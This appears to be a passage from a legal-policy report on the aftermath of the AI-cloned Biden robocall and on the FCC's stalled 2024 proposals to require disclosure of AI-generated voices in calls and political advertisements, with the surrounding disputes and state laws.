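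New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. He went on trial in Belknap County Superior Court in June 2025 and faced decades in prison if convicted. He testified that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about unregulated AI in campaigns, and that he intended the call to be "my one good deed this year".

The consultant argued in his defence that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, the state had voted in January anyway, and Biden had kept his name off the ballot. However, the party eventually seated the state's delegates at its convention. The jury acquitted the consultant of all charges; he said there were 22.

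Jurors don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether they accepted the straw-poll argument, believed the consultant's account of his motive or simply had a reasonable doubt. The straw-poll argument would help him much less against the FCC's fine, because spoofing is illegal if the caller means to harm anybody, and the callbacks to Sullivan would have been just as unwelcome whether or not the primary counted.

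Kramer's acquittal also did not protect him in the civil case, where the plaintiffs had a lower burden of proof. The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that encourages people to vote, had filed the suit in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters. They sued Kramer, Lingo, Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting under the TCPA, two state election laws and the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits intimidating or coercing voters.

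All three companies settled. In March 2025, the plaintiffs and Lingo agreed to dismiss the claims against Lingo. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) ended the case against Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting. A judge approved it on 29 May, according to *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit* (2025), a statement from Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs. The League of Women Voters reported that the two companies agreed to adopt a compliance plan to prevent similar misleading robocalls.

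Kramer lost on all four counts by default, so the case is a weak precedent on voter intimidation because nobody argued his side. Courts disagree about whether private parties can sue under the Voting Rights Act's ban on voter intimidation, and the magistrate judge assumed they could without deciding the point. Records from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire show that she also treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully, which justified tripling the damages. The forfeiture order therefore helped the three voters win damages, although it has not made Kramer pay the government anything.

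In November 2025 Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay the three voters their combined $22,500 either. This time the debt is a court judgment, so the voters can ask the court to enforce it without another trial, and interest is accruing, as The Center Square noted. According to the League of Women Voters, the district judge also permanently barred him from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate or coerce voters in any US election, and from distributing misleading AI-generated political robocalls. If he does either again, the court can hold him in contempt.

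## The proposed disclosure rules for AI calls and political advertisements

The laws that the FCC enforced against Kramer and Lingo do not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. In the summer of 2024, the agency proposed two sets of rules that would require such disclosure, one for phone calls and one for political advertisements on radio and television. It published each set in a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comment on possible rules. The FCC has not adopted a final version of either set, so neither is binding.

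### The proposal for calls

All five commissioners backed the call proposal on 7 August 2024, although Simington had reservations about one part. The FCC would define an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call or text message that uses "computational technology or other machine learning", such as predictive algorithms and large language models, to process natural language and produce the voice or text.

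A sales agent that composes its replies with a language model plainly meets this definition. A dentist's reminder system that reads out appointment times in a flat synthetic voice probably does too, because it turns written language into speech by computation. The dentist could argue that the phrase "other machine learning" limits the definition to software that learns from data, which the oldest speech synthesisers do not, but that argument relies on the word "other" in a clumsily worded sentence. Her patients hardly need a warning that the voice is artificial, and the FCC's stated concern was the greater risk of fraud from sophisticated tools such as voice cloning.

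The FCC asked whether its proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" was too broad or too narrow, and whether it needed a definition at all. One company had suggested covering only AI that creates content, not AI that classifies or predicts. That narrower definition would still cover calls from a dentist whose software creates speech.

Callers would have two new duties. When asking for consent, they would have to disclose clearly that they intend to use AI-generated voice or text, and a telemarketer's written agreement would have to state that the customer specifically agrees to AI-generated content. At the start of each call, the message would have to disclose the AI voice and name who is responsible for the call. For text messages, only the consent duty would apply, and only if an autodialer sends them.

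The draft rule would require callers to "disclose whether the call uses" an AI-generated voice. Read literally, this would require a school that plays a recording of its head teacher to say that the voice is not AI-generated. The FCC's explanation mentions only callers who use AI, so the wording is probably careless.

For political calls to landlines that don't need consent, only the announcement at the start of the call would matter. It would be useful when a campaign openly uses a clone of its own candidate's voice, but much less so against someone like Kramer, whose message already failed to name him and who was unlikely to add that the president's voice was fake.

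Banks and other large companies already hold consents from millions of customers who were told nothing about AI. The FCC asked whether those consents should remain valid, either indefinitely or for a limited time. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same company, and whether a special tone or an on-screen icon would work better than a spoken announcement.

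The consent duty looks legally weaker since the Eleventh Circuit's 2025 decision, because a customer can consent to artificial-voice calls, in the ordinary sense of "consent", without anybody mentioning AI. The announcement requirement is probably easier to defend, because the TCPA separately lets the FCC set technical and procedural standards for systems that transmit artificial voices.

### Speech aids and tools that listen in

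The proposal would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from the TCPA's consent and identification requirements when they use technology designed to help them communicate by phone, whether or not it involves AI. They would not have to prove their disability. The exemption would not cover advertising or telemarketing, so the canvasser who types sentences for a device to read aloud could rely on it when asking strangers for their votes, but not when selling them insurance.

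The TCPA's conditions for exemptions are difficult to apply to speech aids. The FCC proposed no numerical limit on calls, reasoning that the ban on telemarketing would keep the number down. That is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires a limit. The agency also thought it unreasonable to expect disabled callers to check that every call is free for the recipient.

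As an alternative, the FCC asked whether it could define "artificial or prerecorded voice" to exclude speech aids altogether. That would avoid both conditions, but the FCC had already ruled that soundboard calls were covered, so it would have to explain why a person typing into a speech device differs from a soundboard operator.

In the same document, the FCC asked about tools that detect AI-generated or fraudulent calls but proposed no rules for them. Google was testing software that runs on the phone and looks for conversation patterns typical of scams. Microsoft offered phone companies a service that analyses calls within their networks. A project called OriginStory was trying to mark speech as human as it was spoken, so that the listener's phone could check the mark. This would reduce the need to analyse what people say, but until most phones could add the mark, its absence would be weak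 evidence that a voice was AI-generated.

The Google and Microsoft tools have to process the words of both people on a call. If the law required the caller's consent, a scammer could defeat the tool by refusing, but if it required only the recipient's, an honest caller might never know that software was analysing a private conversation. The FCC asked whether it should instead restrict what the tools do with calls, for example by banning them from recording conversations, keeping transcripts or using the analysis for anything else. It also asked whether it had the authority to do so. Simington objected to this part of the document, calling endorsement of widespread third-party monitoring of calls "beyond the pale".

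### The proposal for political advertisements

Two weeks before the call proposal, on 25 July 2024, the FCC had released its plan for political advertisements, which passed by three votes to two along party lines, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Proposes Labeling and Disclosure Rules for AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2024). The notice on govinfo covers both candidate advertisements and issue advertisements. The rules would apply to:

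- radio and television stations
- cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio companies, for programming under their own exclusive control
- companies that produce programmes in the US and broadcast them back into the country from foreign stations

They would not apply to social media or online streaming services.

Under the proposal, a television station that agrees to sell advertising time to a Senate campaign would have to tell the campaign about the disclosure rule at that point and ask whether the advertisement contains AI-generated content, such as a generated shot of an overcrowded hospital. The station could rely on the campaign's answer.

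If the campaign says its advertisement contains AI-generated content, the station would have to announce, immediately before or during the advertisement: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could read the sentence aloud or show it on screen for at least four seconds in letters at least 4% of the picture's height. A radio station would have to read out a nearly identical sentence. The station would also put the notice in its online political file, the public record of who has asked to buy political airtime.

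If the campaign said no, the station would air the advertisement without an announcement. The FCC hadn't decided what should happen if the campaign never answered, or if a "credible third party" told the station that the answer was false. It also hadn't decided how to treat advertisements inside network programmes, where the local station never deals with the buyer.

The campaign could still use the hospital shot, because the FCC proposed requiring disclosure rather than banning AI content. The agency expected AI to benefit campaigns, for example by letting a candidate speak to voters in several languages in her own voice and by helping poorer campaigns produce advertisements cheaply.

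### The dispute over labelling advertisements

The FCC relied mainly on its general power to make rules in the public interest, which it had used before to regulate broadcasters' contests. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, replied that Congress had given the agency only specific powers over political advertising: to secure equal access for candidates, keep records of advertisements and identify sponsors. In his view, the agency couldn't use a general power to go further. AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, also argued that the FCC was exceeding its authority.

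The contest rules support the FCC's case, but a court could reasonably distinguish a station's own contest from a candidate's speech. The agency acknowledged that its general power doesn't extend to cable operators and asked whether another part of the statute might cover them.

Carr also pointed out that stations may not censor candidates' advertisements, and asked how they could refuse one for lacking a disclosure. But the FCC proposed that stations add an announcement, not that they refuse the advertisement. His concern about complaints from third parties is stronger. He predicted that partisans would flood stations with complaints about their opponents' advertisements, and he cited a 2022 appeals court decision that limits the FCC's power to make stations investigate what sponsors tell them. Under that decision, the FCC can require stations to ask the buyer one question, but it might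 not be able to make them look into every credible tip.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, was divided over whether the FCC should act. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, warned that the rules would fall within the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction, while its vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, thought the two agencies' efforts could complement each other. Carr agreed with Cooksey. In *Comment In the Matter of Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, the Center for American Progress (2024) argued that the FEC's authority over disclaimers did not prevent the FCC from acting. The FCC's rules would also cover elections for governor and state legislature, which the FEC doesn't regulate, so Carr's objection applies at most to federal races.

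The FEC was already considering a petition for a regulation clarifying that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in federal campaigns covers deceptive AI content. The petition came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that also supported the FCC's proposal. On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to write the regulation and instead issued an interpretive rule stating that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ban covers a candidate who fraudulently poses as an opponent's campaign, for example, but it doesn't require anyone to label AI content. The FEC's decision made conflicting federal labels less likely, but it didn't settle whether the FCC had the power to require its own.

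Carr's next objection was that viewers would see a label on television but not on the same advertisement online, and might conclude that the online version was real. Broadcast Law Blog's *artificial intelligence in political ads* describes a 2026 YouTube advertisement attacking James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate. It showed a convincing AI version of him reading what were apparently his own tweets and adding approving remarks such as "so true", with a small "AI Generated" disclaimer in one corner. The FCC's proposal would have required an announcement if a television station had aired this advertisement, but not on YouTube.

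Carr cited no evidence that viewers would draw the wrong conclusion, though it seems plausible that some would. That risk is a better reason to cover online advertisements too than to leave broadcast ones unlabelled. Only Congress could readily require labels online, and NAB (2024), in *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters*, favoured legislation over an FCC rule.

The critics' most persuasive objection was that the label was too broad. The FCC would apply it to images, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person or event. Carr argued that this could describe almost any modern advertisement, and that lawyers would tell clients to label everything to be safe. FIRE (2024), a free-speech group, argued that the labels were likely to mislead. A candidate who used AI to translate her own speech into Spanish would get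 the same label as one who fabricated a confession by her opponent, and viewers wouldn't learn which part of either advertisement was artificial.

The FCC considered its definition "straightforward and simple to apply". A narrower one, limited to realistic depictions of things that never happened, would give viewers more useful information. But the broad definition lets a campaign disclose its use of AI without admitting that it is trying to deceive anybody.

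The breadth of the label also matters under the First Amendment, because the government would be requiring stations to attach a message to political speech. The FCC tentatively concluded that its rules would survive even the strictest constitutional test, since voters need to know about AI content and disclosure restricts speech less than a ban. Courts have accepted that reasoning for disclosures about who paid for an advertisement. A label disclosing the use of AI is harder to defend if it covers harmless editing, because the government's interest is preventing deception.

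Simington also opposed the proposal, according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. In his dissent, Carr also objected to the timing. The public would still be commenting in September, when early voting began in some states, and he called the plan "a recipe for chaos". His objections to the FCC's authority still applied after the 2024 election, when the timing no longer mattered. They also help explain why he could support the call proposal two weeks later. The TCPA expressly regulates artificial voices on the phone, and Carr noted that the call proposal mostly just implemented that statute.

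### Where the proposals stand

Carr became chairman in January 2025, and both proposals appear to be dormant. The FCC's August *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) lists the call proposal under "Long-Term Actions" with its next action "undetermined". The "long-term" label alone is weak evidence, because the main TCPA proceeding had it too, yet the FCC scheduled a September vote on a draft order about revoking consent. But the agenda shows no step on the call proposal in the 22 months after the comment period closed on 25 October 2024, which suggests that it is not a priority.

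The advertisement proposal has not produced a rule either, and the FCC doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it. Broadcast Law Blog wrote in March 2026 that efforts by the FCC, the FEC and Congress had produced no national rules. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) confirmed in June that federal law did not yet regulate such advertisements. The FCC is unlikely to revive the proposal under Carr, who called it unlawful. He would have fewer reasons to oppose the call rules, though he has also warned against AI-specific rules for problems that aren't specific to AI.

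State law has filled part of the gap. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, up from 11 about two years earlier. Most require a disclosure, but the wording and scope vary, and in a few states the criminal and civil statutes are inconsistent with each other. Minnesota goes further and prohibits AI depictions of candidates doing things they never did, unless they consent. Some states exempt broadcasters, as Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising* notes, so a campaign may have to include a disclosure that the station has no duty to check.

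These state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the FCC to start a separate proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The standard would concern AI models, not callers or political advertisers, but *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (Nevada Broadcasters Association, 2025) warned that the order might also affect state rules on AI in political advertisements.
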